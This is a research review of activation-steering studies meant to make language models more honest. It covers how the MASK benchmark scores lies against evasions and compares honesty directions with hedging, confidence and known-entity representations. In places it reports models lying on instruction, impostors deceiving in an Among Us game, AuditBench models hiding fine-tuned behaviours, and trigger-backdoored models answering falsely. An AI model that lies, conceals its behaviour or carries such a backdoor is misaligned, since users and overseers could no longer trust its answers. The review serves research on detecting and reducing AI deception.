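The official honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so responses in this third group count fully toward it. Llama-3.2-1B lied in 13.1% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested, and so scores 86.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and scores 73.4%. But Llama made an honest statement in only 13.9% of cases, compared with 47.6% for Claude.

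In an intervention related to steering, Ren and colleagues trained small add-ons to a model's weights to move its activations towards those it has when told to be honest. This raised the honesty score by 6.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 13.1 for Llama-2-13B. A system prompt asking for honesty raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. Some of these gains could come from the models evading questions they had previously answered with lies.

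The later studies *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) use the word "honesty" for different quantities. One can tell these quantities apart by comparing each study's score before steering with the shares that Ren and colleagues published for the same model.

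| Model | Honest statements, original study | Not lying, original study | Steering study | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 76.5% | Góral and colleagues | 20.8% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 61.0% | Góral and colleagues | 27.0% → 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.5% | 52.3% | Góral and colleagues | 23.4% → 30.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.7% | 55.1% | Herbster and colleagues | 53.6% → 81.2% |

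In Góral and colleagues' study, the starting scores are close to the share of honest statements, so evasions probably earn no credit. Herbster and colleagues describe their starting score as the fraction of honest answers, but it is close to the share of replies that aren't lies, so it almost certainly counts evasions as honest.

This makes the smaller gains more informative. Góral and colleagues built a direction at each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts and applied it most strongly in the middle layers, tapering off on either side. Llama-3.1-8B gained 17.2 points. If evasions earn nothing, the model must have stated its belief more often. In the original study it lied in 23.5% of cases, while evasions and missing beliefs made up 57.7%. Unless steering removed nearly three quarters of the lies, some of the gain must have come from cases of evasion or missing belief, which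 is the opposite of what a hedging direction would do.

One reason for caution is that Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and report results on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. If the steering was also active during the neutral questions, it may have made the model's apparent beliefs more consistent, which would also raise the score. The results also depend on which layers are steered. Steering a single layer lowered the scores of both Qwen models in the table but raised a Mistral model's score from 18.9% to 40.7%, a larger gain than it got from steering spread across layers.

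For Llama-3.3-70B, the rise from 53.6% to 81.2% means that lies fell from about 46% of cases to 19%. It is less clear whether evasions or honest statements replaced them. With the original study's figures as the baseline, the share of honest statements would have stayed near 25% if every avoided lie became an evasion, and risen to about 52% if every one became a statement of belief.

General damage to the model could also have contributed, because MASK doesn't count an unclear reply as a lie. The variant that reached 81.2% lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%. But another variant lost only about three points on MMLU and still reached 75.5%, so damage is unlikely to be the main cause.

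Herbster and colleagues' own test of 112 scenarios provides better evidence on disclosure. In each scenario, the system prompt tells the model that it made a particular mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructs it to deflect. The affected user then asks about the mistake. A judge model scores the reply from 0 to 100, where 45 to 59 means non-committal avoidance, 60 to 75 means partial disclosure, and higher scores mean fuller disclosure.

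Without steering, the average score was 24. Three steering variants raised it to 62, 75 and 77, compared with 93 for a model told to be honest. Evasive replies can't score above 59, so an average of 77 requires at least (77 − 59) / (100 − 59) = 44% of replies to disclose at least part of the truth. For the average of 62, the same calculation guarantees only 7%. So the two best variants did more than replace lies with evasions, but the weakest may not have done much more than that.

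These gains depended on steering the prompt as well as the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model wrote, the averages were 38 to 42. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the influence of the instruction to deceive. If so, part of the benefit comes from making the model less likely to follow that instruction, and that part might not extend to lies that have another cause.

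Herbster and colleagues also tried the direction in two settings where nobody instructs the model to lie in this way. In one, a game modelled on *Among Us*, steering the two impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with one variant and 80% with another. But a vague or confused impostor would also lose. They attribute the change to honesty because, they say, these variants cause no measurable loss of ability, but the variant that reached 95% lost 16 points on MMLU.

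Vagueness is a less plausible explanation for the results in the second setting. AuditBench contains models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour that they won't admit to, and an AI investigator tries to identify it. The investigator succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases with honesty steering as a tool, compared with 42% to 44% without it. It needs specific information to identify a behaviour, and hedges and refusals don't provide that.

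### A scheme for scoring steered replies

The ambiguity in these studies comes from summary scores that combine several kinds of reply. To avoid it, one can first establish what the model believes by asking each question neutrally many times with steering switched off. Questions with a settled answer, right or wrong, count as known. One then sorts the steered replies to the known questions into four classes:

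- **Matches belief:** a flat statement of the model's usual answer.
- **Contradicts belief:** a flat statement of something else.
- **Hedged:** an answer with words that weaken the commitment.
- **Abstains:** no answer, for whatever reason.

For questions the model doesn't know, there is no settled belief to match or contradict, so the first two classes merge into flat guesses.

The following numbers are invented. They describe a model's replies to 100 questions before steering and after steering with each of two directions. The model knows the answers to 60 of the questions. In this example, the model's beliefs are correct, its hedged answers to those 60 questions state its beliefs, and all its guesses are wrong.

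| Invented example | Before | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: matches belief | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Known: contradicts belief | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Known: hedged | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Known: abstains | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Not known: flat guess | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| Not known: hedged | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Not known: abstains | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| *Not lying, as on MASK* | 76% | 96% | 96% |
| *True, as on TruthfulQA* | 42% | 72% | 72% |
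| *Informative* | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| *True × informative* | 38% | 58% | 46% |

Directions A and B score equally on not lying and on truth. With A, the 20 eliminated lies become unhedged statements of belief. With B, the model makes fewer such statements than it did before steering, and its replies to questions whose answers it knows become hedged or empty. A has the better combined score, but B's is also better than the unsteered model's.

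Informativeness falls from 90% to 80% even with direction A, because the model abstains more often when it doesn't know the answer, as an honest model should. Vicuna's drop from 93% to 84% could be equally harmless, or it could come from the model refusing questions whose answers it knew. Distinguishing the two would require separate counts for known and unknown questions.

Hedged answers and abstentions each need a further label. A hedged answer can state the model's belief or contradict it. When the model knows the answer, an abstention such as "I don't know" falsely denies that knowledge, while "I'd rather not say" only evades the question. If all 20 abstentions under B were denials of knowledge, the model would be telling as many lies as before.

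How the judge treats hedges can matter too. If the judge counted a hedged answer as a clear statement, the share of replies that match belief would go from 32 to 36 under B, and the direction would look slightly beneficial by that measure as well. Ren and colleagues checked 150 of their examples by hand, and the final result agreed with the automatic one 86.4% of the time. A similar check should cover hedged replies in particular, and the checkers shouldn't know which replies came from the steered model.

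Recording how the answer to each question changed also helps, because totals can hide changes in opposite directions. One can repeat the count at several steering strengths and with random directions that disturb the model equally. Steering along a direction for verbal uncertainty would also show what the table looks like when hedging is the intended effect.

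## Comparing the direction with directions for expressed and internal confidence

If steering along an honesty direction makes a model hedge more, the direction may overlap with one for hedging. One can test this by building a hedging direction and comparing the two. Researchers have also built directions for several other forms of confidence, and these often have little in common with each other, so an honesty direction should be compared with each one separately.

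### A direction for hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, built a direction they call the verbal uncertainty feature. Verbal uncertainty is the doubt a listener would infer from the words alone, or one minus expressed certainty. They asked chat models short factual questions and told them to hedge if unsure. They sampled several answers to each question, had a larger model rate how decisive the answers sounded, and averaged the results to get the question's verbal uncertainty. They then took the activations at the last token of each question and subtracted the average for questions with the least hedged answers from the average for those with the most hedged answers.

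They did this separately for three datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA). In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the three directions were very similar from the middle layers onwards. In Llama, the directions also stayed similar when the researchers changed the judge model or replaced it with a measure of how closely each answer resembled stock phrases such as "I simply don't know".

Adding the direction made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The TriviaQA direction had the same effect on the other two datasets. On NQ-Open, using the direction to steer answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors raised the average verbal uncertainty of Llama's wrong answers from 0.37 to 0.54. Steering them with random vectors instead raised it only to 0.38.

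This direction probably represents more than hedging. The judge is instructed to give the maximum uncertainty score to any reply that avoids the question, so the uncertain set probably includes many refusals. The two sets also contain different questions. Questions that make a model hedge are usually harder and more obscure, and the activations are taken before the answer, so the direction may reflect the difficulty of the question as much as the wording of the answer.

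One could isolate the wording by scripting a flat and a hedged version of the same answer to each question ("It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure") and taking the difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies. The disadvantage is that the model hasn't chosen to hedge, so it makes sense to compare an honesty direction with both this direction and one computed from replies where the model chose whether to hedge.

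### Semantic entropy

For internal confidence, Ji and colleagues use semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to a question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. One of their examples asks when McDonald's sold a million burgers. In four of the ten samples, the model replied that it couldn't verify this, three gave a date in the mid-1950s, and the other three each formed a group of their own. The semantic entropy is

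−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.69 = 1.42.

Ten answers with different meanings would give the maximum semantic entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give 0, even if all ten were refusals. When Ji and colleagues asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, the model replied ten times that it didn't know, so it counted as perfectly certain.

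A model that always replies "I don't know" has zero semantic entropy whether it is telling the truth or lying. One should therefore calculate semantic entropy from answers to a neutral question that asks for a best guess, or count refusals separately.

Verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy were only moderately correlated. The correlation ranged from 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA to 0.71 for Llama-3.1-70B on TriviaQA, and averaged about 0.3 for the three smaller models. Refusals explain some of the mismatch, because they combine high verbal uncertainty with zero entropy, and 31% of PopQA questions received only refusals. But the models also gave many wrong answers without hedging when their entropy was high.

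### Accuracy and stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared this number with the model's real chance of being right. They prompted the model to solve a problem, to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, or to do both.

For the accuracy direction, they trained a linear probe on activations from the first prompt to predict how often the model answered correctly over 50 attempts. For the stated-confidence direction, they trained another on activations from the second prompt to predict the rating. Both sets of activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

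In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output at layer 21 correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. But the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when it rates itself.

Miao and Ungar found a different geometry when they used differences of means instead of probes. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the directions for high stated confidence and high accuracy reached +0.26 at layer 21. When it asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15. They call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect, because they think solving the problem interferes with rating it. However, the joint prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from before the answer,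 so any interference must begin before the model writes out its reasoning.

A toy model shows how probes and differences of means can give different results on the same data. Suppose accuracy and stated confidence are each +1 or −1, lie along perpendicular axes, and have a correlation of ρ across questions. One probe can predict accuracy perfectly from the first axis alone, and another can predict confidence perfectly from the second, so the two probes are perpendicular whatever ρ is. The difference of means for accuracy also includes the average difference in confidence, so it points along (1, ρ), and the one for confidence points along (ρ, 1). The cosine between these two directions is 2ρ / (1 + ρ²).

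A correlation of 0.13 gives a cosine of 0.26, and a correlation of −0.35 gives −0.62. The reversal could therefore have occurred simply because the model tended to give higher ratings to questions it got wrong under the joint prompt. An honesty direction built as a difference of means has the same weakness. In the earlier persona example, honesty and certainty are perpendicular, yet the direction (2, −1.4) has a cosine of −0.57 with the certainty axis.

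### Where a confidence rating comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for where a model forms its confidence rating. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own answer, followed by a line break and a request for a rating. Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating also changed it, but at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

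They also copied activations at the line break after the answer from one question to another. When an answer the model had rated highly received the activation from a low-rated one, its rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Stopping the last token from attending to the question and answer barely changed the rating. With a short prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the line break disrupted the rating much more. The model therefore seems to store an assessment right after its answer and retrieve it when asked.

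The researchers had another model check the answers for hedging, in case the stored signal was only a record of it. The answers were usually only a few tokens long, and the model found no hedging words such as "maybe" or "probably". The signal was also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on these probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. The same signal might still cause hedging in a longer reply.

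Ji and colleagues read activations before the answer, as do Miao and Ungar. Kumaran and colleagues found the causally important signal after the answer, and many honesty directions are computed from activations averaged over the whole reply. A low cosine between directions from different tokens or layers may therefore come from the difference in position alone.

### Commitment to an answer

A confidence rating may also reflect whether the model will stick with an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. They then decided whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know", a step they hadn't been told about in advance. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.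 The probability of the chosen answer predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

One explanation is that the decision depends only on whether the rating is above a threshold, which would make the decision easier to predict than correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the answer's probability could explain. In four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The ratings therefore seem to contain information about commitment that isn't evidence for the answer.

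In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activation just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The cosine between the two probes was −0.01. Kumaran also built difference-of-means directions for the rating and for the answer's probability. These overlapped much more, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 at the layers where the decision was easiest to predict, and about 0.80 at one layer of Gemma 3.

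When Kumaran removed the overlap between the two directions in Gemma 4 and steered with what remained of each, both still changed how often the model replied "I don't know". Perpendicular directions can therefore affect the same behaviour. An honesty direction that overlapped with either one could change how often a model denies knowledge without making it more honest.

### Words, numbers and longer conversations

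A direction that makes a model say "might" does not necessarily affect its numerical ratings. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories. For example, a pencil is in one of three boxes, and the clues may or may not reveal which one. The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's calculation into many features, to find the 20 features most responsible for expressing uncertainty.

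They then amplified these features on questions where the model had been overconfident. This corrected 32 of 34 errors when the right response was a word like "might" or "could", 30 of 82 when it was "I don't know", and only 1 of 241 when it was a rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings may have been harder to change because the model gave the top rating an average probability of 0.95 on these errors, so the features could be relevant to ratings without having a visible effect. The experiment also tested only one small model on logic puzzles, where the uncertainty comes from missing clues rather than missing knowledge.

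Uncertainty may also come in several kinds. *U-Space* (2026) describes separate directions for ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. One test used matched prompts that create uncertainty without containing any words for it. The words that best matched the general direction included "dubious", "suspicious", "questionable", "weird" and "prank". These words describe claims that are hard to believe. Lies are often implausible, so an honesty direction could overlap with the general uncertainty direction even if neither has much to do with hedging.

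*Not One Belief* tracked four measures of confidence across the same conversations. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept asking, even when accuracy stayed flat or improved. The likelihood of the answer often rose on the same turns. P(True) hardly moved unless the user proposed a wrong answer. When this made the model abandon a correct answer, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85.

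The fourth measure was a probe trained to predict correctness on the first turn and left unchanged afterwards. Its score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer when asked again. The probe seems to have tracked persistence rather than truth, although on questions outside the training data the pattern held mainly for this model. An honesty direction tested only on first replies could have the same problem.

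### Evidence for a common source

Some evidence points against separate signals. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, and treated the output as the model's confidence. They then blanked out part of the question, such as the name of the person it was about, and restored the original activations in one place at a time. Largely the same places restored both the model's correct answer and the probe's confidence. Switching off layers instead gave a similar result. The study covers eight models and five datasets, most of which test factual recall.

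Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of a model produce both its answers and its uncertainty. The directions could still be nearly perpendicular, because one layer can write many directions into the residual stream. Their measure of uncertainty is closer to Miao and Ungar's accuracy direction than to hedging or stated confidence. We should expect some agreement between the parts that affect answers and those that affect uncertainty, because a model that can't identify the person in a question will presumably lose both its answer and its confidence.

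The study's causal tracing also leaves out questions on which the model was confidently wrong, where confidence and accuracy differ most. In one exception, a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer. The study still gives reason to expect that steering in these layers will often change confidence and answers together.

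### Which directions to build

Researchers should compare an honesty direction with directions for at least four other things: hedging in the reply, stated confidence, the model's chance of being right, and its willingness to stand by an answer. The examples used to find these four directions should all be sincere replies, because otherwise the directions may partly represent honesty. The activations should come from the same layer and tokens as those used for the honesty direction.

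Miao and Ungar built a steering direction for stated confidence from 11 versions of their rating prompt. Three of them mention honesty, including one that tells the model to be honest about its uncertainty. An honesty direction built from instructions could overlap with the confidence direction because of this shared wording, so it would be safer to leave those three prompts out.

It would be desirable for the honesty direction to overlap with a direction for one kind of confidence, the probability the model gives to its own statement, because that probability should be low for lies. Asad and colleagues found that a low self-reported probability detected deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt required a false answer, and up to 0.89 when it didn't. But some models fine-tuned to answer falsely after a trigger gave their false answers a high probability.

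In the same study, however, human readers compared pairs of deceptive answers, and in 78% of cases they said they would rather follow the one to which the model had reported stronger commitment. A persuasive lie can therefore combine low belief with high commitment. If a confidence direction mixes belief and commitment, its overlap with the honesty direction will be hard to interpret.

### Cosine similarity and its baselines

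The cosine between two random directions in a space with *d* dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. The range is only slightly wider for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions. The cosines below 0.04 that Miao and Ungar report are therefore close to chance.

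Real activations are less evenly spread. If most of their variation lies along *k* directions of similar strength, unrelated differences of means will typically have cosines of about 1/√*k* in size, or 0.2 when *k* = 25. A cosine of 0.26 would then be unremarkable, even though it is far outside the random range for 3,584 dimensions. Shuffling the labels in the confidence data many times and rebuilding the direction each time gives a realistic baseline. Directions for unrelated properties, such as the topic of the question, are a useful second baseline.

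Noise lowers the cosine even between two estimates of the same direction, so an upper reference is also useful. One can split the honesty data in half, build a direction from each half and compute their cosine, then do the same with the confidence data. Suppose the cosine is 0.64 between the two honesty directions, 0.81 between the two confidence directions, and 0.36 between one of these honesty directions and one of these confidence directions. Dividing 0.36 by √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72 gives 0.5 as an estimate of the cosine without noise.

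The method used to build each direction also has a large influence. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five estimates of a single deception direction for this reason, and treats cosines well below 1 as a sign that the methods found different directions. If two methods disagree about deception, a low cosine between deception by one method and confidence by the other means little. The published cosines between confidence directions show a similar dependence on method:

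| Directions | Model | Method | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and stated confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Probes | Below 0.04 |
| Accuracy and stated confidence, rating only | Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | Up to 0.26 |
| Accuracy and stated confidence, rating and solving | Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | Down to −0.63 |
| Correctness and the later decision to answer | Gemma 4 31B | Probes | −0.01 |
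| Stated confidence and answer probability | Gemma 4 31B | Difference of means | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Stated confidence and answer probability | Gemma 3 27B | Difference of means | About 0.80 |

The cosines are near zero for the probes and much larger for the differences of means, as in the toy model. The method may not be the only reason, because the properties being compared also differ between rows. It would be sensible to calculate the cosine with both methods for an honesty direction.

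### Why a low cosine does not prove independence

The cosine between two directions does not depend on how much activations vary along them. Suppose an honesty direction is (0.995, 0.1) and certainty lies along the second axis, so the cosine between them is only 0.1. If changing a lie to a truth moves the activation by 1 along the first axis, and changing a hedged statement to a flat one moves it by 10 along the second, both changes shift the honesty score by about 1, making it as sensitive to certainty as to honesty.

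Scores along two directions can be closely related even when the directions are perpendicular. For example, if the first and second entries of the activations have a correlation of 0.8 across replies, then so do the scores along (1, 0) and (0, 1). A version of the cosine that accounts for this is the correlation between the two scores, **a**ᵀΣ**b** / √(**a**ᵀΣ**a** × **b**ᵀΣ**b**), where **a** and **b** are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Ying and co-authors in which a covariance-weighted cosine was a better predictor than the plain cosine of how well probes transfer to new data.

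A model can also represent a property along several directions, but a probe finds only one. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence. The angles between the two sets were close to those between random sets. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its original fit (R²) after they removed the ten accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% after they removed the ten confidence directions. These results are much better evidence of separation than one low cosine, but the accuracy probe still lost up to 28% of its fit at some layers. Combinations of the two sets also reached a correlation of 0.40 at one layer and 0.23 to 0.36 at most others.

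A low cosine between the honesty direction and a confidence direction doesn't show that they stay separate, because later layers can combine directions that were separate earlier, as Kumaran's steering of abstention suggests. A high cosine isn't conclusive either. If the cosine is 0.8, the part of the honesty direction perpendicular to the confidence direction still has 0.6 times the full length, and that part may be what detects lies.

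### Scoring each direction on the other's data

Applying the honesty direction to the sincere answers from the confidence datasets shows whether it ranks hedged answers above unhedged ones, or confident answers above unsure ones. Applying each confidence direction to the honesty dataset shows whether it separates lies from honest replies. Each AUROC needs to be compared with the range that random directions give on the same examples.

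If the honesty direction separates unhedged from hedged sincere answers with an AUROC of, say, 0.85, its scores vary with hedging or with something correlated with it, such as difficulty. If the hedging direction separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of, say, 0.80, this suggests that lies and honest replies in the honesty dataset differ in hedging. Together, the two results would mean that hedging could account for much of the honesty direction's success on that dataset. If only the first result holds, the honesty direction may work well on that dataset but fail on data where lies and honest replies differ in hedging.

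The direction should stay fixed when it is tested on new data. Jayabahu recommends reporting its score next to that of a probe refitted on the new data, because the refitted probe's score shows whether the activations still encode the property.

### Cross-steering

Cross-steering means steering with the honesty direction and measuring confidence, then steering with a confidence direction and measuring honesty. The model's replies are a better measure of honesty than the honesty score at the steered layer, which isn't useful because it changes automatically if the two directions overlap at all. The replies can be sorted into statements that match the model's belief, statements that contradict it, hedged answers and abstentions.

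If the honesty direction mostly carries caution, steering with it should change these classes in about the same way as steering with the hedging direction. If it carries honesty, it should produce more statements of what the model believes, while the hedging direction should mainly add phrases like "I think" to whatever the model was going to say. The comparison requires the two directions and a random control to disturb next-token predictions equally, which equal steering strengths don't guarantee. Ji and colleagues found that the same strength affected Qwen2.5 much less than the other two models, because its activations are larger.

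Steering in both directions is useful because the effects may not mirror each other. When Mazzaccara and colleagues suppressed the 20 main uncertainty features, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 main certainty features had no effect, and the model still answered with certainty. They infer that certainty is the model's default and that expressing uncertainty requires a small set of features to override it. Subtracting a confidence direction might therefore not be enough to make a model hedge.

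Tests that steer a model with a confidence direction should also measure its accuracy on ordinary questions. Miao and Ungar found that when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in one reply, steering the rating more strongly made its solutions worse. A drop in correct statements after such steering could therefore come from lost ability rather than dishonesty.

### The missing comparison

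A limited literature search found no published cosine between an honesty direction and a direction for hedging, stated confidence or accuracy, and no study that steered with both to compare the effects. Al Zami and colleagues come closest, but the wording direction they compare with honesty contrasts denials of knowledge with claims to know, rather than hedged answers with unhedged ones. *Rift* (2026), which proposes detecting deception from internal conflict, lists as future work distinguishing a model that knowingly lies from one that is uncertain.

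The comparison would need little new material. Ji and colleagues have published their code, and their study and Miao and Ungar's both used openly available models from the same three families. Anyone with an honesty direction for Llama-3.1-8B could rebuild the hedging, accuracy and stated-confidence directions in that model and run all three tests.

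## Comparing the direction with representations of known and unknown answers

A language model that lacks an answer can give a hedged guess or answer "I don't know". Language models contain representations that influence whether they answer "I don't know", and some of these mainly reflect whether the model recognises the name in the question. If an honesty direction overlaps with these representations, steering along it could make a model answer "I don't know" more often, even to questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

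### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such representations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + **b**

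Here **b** is a constant, and most of the coefficients *a* are zero for any given input. Each direction **d** is a feature. The training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out what a feature responds to from the inputs that activate it. Raising a feature's coefficient is the same as steering along its direction.

The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active on many more known entities than unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories. The best feature for known entities responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the best feature for unknown entities responded to "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs that came out after the models' knowledge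 cutoff, the unknown-entity features were more active and the known-entity features were less active.

These features respond to the name, not to the question about it. A model may recognise a basketball player without having learned where he went to school, so a known-entity feature is at best a rough guide to whether the model has learned a particular answer.

In the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question about unknown entities. Preventing the model from writing to that feature's direction greatly reduced how often it declined, and adding the known-entity feature reduced it slightly. The effects were weaker in the chat versions of a larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B. These were strong interventions, with added vectors about twice as long as the activations.

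The counts come from questions the model couldn't answer, so the extra denials were honest. For known entities, Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which the steered model declines a question about a famous basketball player, which shows that false denials can happen but not how often they do.

Steering may also interfere with the model's recall of facts. Some attention heads collect facts about the entity, and they attend to its name more when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities. A model that says "I don't know" while steered may therefore be unable to retrieve the answer, in which case it would not be lying.

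The researchers also asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity. Adding the unknown-entity feature to questions about known entities shifted probability from "Yes" to "No", while adding the known-entity feature to questions about unknown entities had a smaller effect in the other direction. Without steering, the model already tended to answer "Yes" about unknown entities.

In an older Gemma chat model, they found another feature that was more active before wrong answers than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to news reports that the cause of a fire is under investigation or that a patient's condition "was not disclosed". Since the second example involves withheld information, an honesty direction built from scenes of concealment might overlap with this feature even if the feature has nothing to do with lying.

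### Declining by default

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises evidence that a model declines to answer by default, rather than only when something signals that it lacks the answer. A circuit that makes the model decline is active unless features for known entities suppress it. If these features suppress it by mistake, the model hallucinates.

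Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work this way. Its "can't answer" features become active whenever a user addresses the assistant. The name Michael Jordan activates known-entity and known-answer features that suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model can answer that he plays basketball. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate these suppressing features, and the model replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. When researchers artificially activate the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model names a seemingly random sport. Something similar can happen without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognises, the model gives a famous one that he didn't write.

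A direction could therefore cause denials by strengthening the "can't answer" features or by weakening the features that suppress them. These two changes may have different effects. In Haiku, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, but inhibiting the known-answer features sometimes made it respond with words such as "Hypothetical".

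Role-play can also affect representations of known and unknown answers. When a Claude Haiku model plays a child, an "I don't know" feature becomes more active on a question the model can normally answer. Honesty directions built from personas could capture this effect, especially if some of the deceptive personas feign ignorance, as some in *The Geometry of Lies* do.

### A replication with misleading success

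In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger reasoning model. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). A difference of means reached 0.859 and a logistic regression probe reached 0.887, but neither score was statistically distinguishable from the feature's. This is convenient for testing an honesty direction, because a difference of means between known and unknown entities is much easier to build than a sparse autoencoder.

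Vicentino then tried to use the features for calibration, meaning getting the model to answer when it has the answer and decline when it doesn't. Steering with one feature had no effect on this. Removing 200 features at once made the model confabulate more, although it first looked like a success because its effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of removing random sets of 200. When a judge model checked the answers about known entities, wrong ones had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

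The starting accuracy of 8% limits what this experiment can show about lost knowledge. The model recognised the entities, but most of the questions were evidently too hard for it, so it had few correct answers to lose. The result does show that beating random controls is not enough to establish that an intervention improves a model's responses, because an intervention can have a large and specific effect on how a model responds without making the responses any better.

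### Directions for abstention

Models also abstain for reasons other than missing knowledge. Itai and colleagues built separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Each direction is a difference of means over 64 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in a pair differ in one or two phrases. For missing knowledge, one prompt might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a made-up novel.

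The cosine similarity was 0.163 between the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.190 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. All three are well above what random vectors would give in 2,560 dimensions, but directions computed as differences of means can overlap this much even when they are unrelated.

Other researchers have compared the directions for missing knowledge and harm, with very different results:

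| Study | Model | Cosine | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* | Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | Highest cosine |
| Son and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | Highest cosine |
| Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?* | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | Highest cosine |
| Aaliyan | Gemma-2-9B | 0.12 | Top layer for safety |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 | Most effective for steering |

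The model can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because two of the studies used the same Gemma model. The prompts are a more likely cause. Son and colleagues closely matched their two kinds of prompt. For example, one asked for a fictional person's phone number and the other for a real private person's. They also kept only sets of prompts where every model refused both requests and answered both harmless counterparts. Each of their directions therefore contrasts refusing with answering, so both will include whatever all refusals share.

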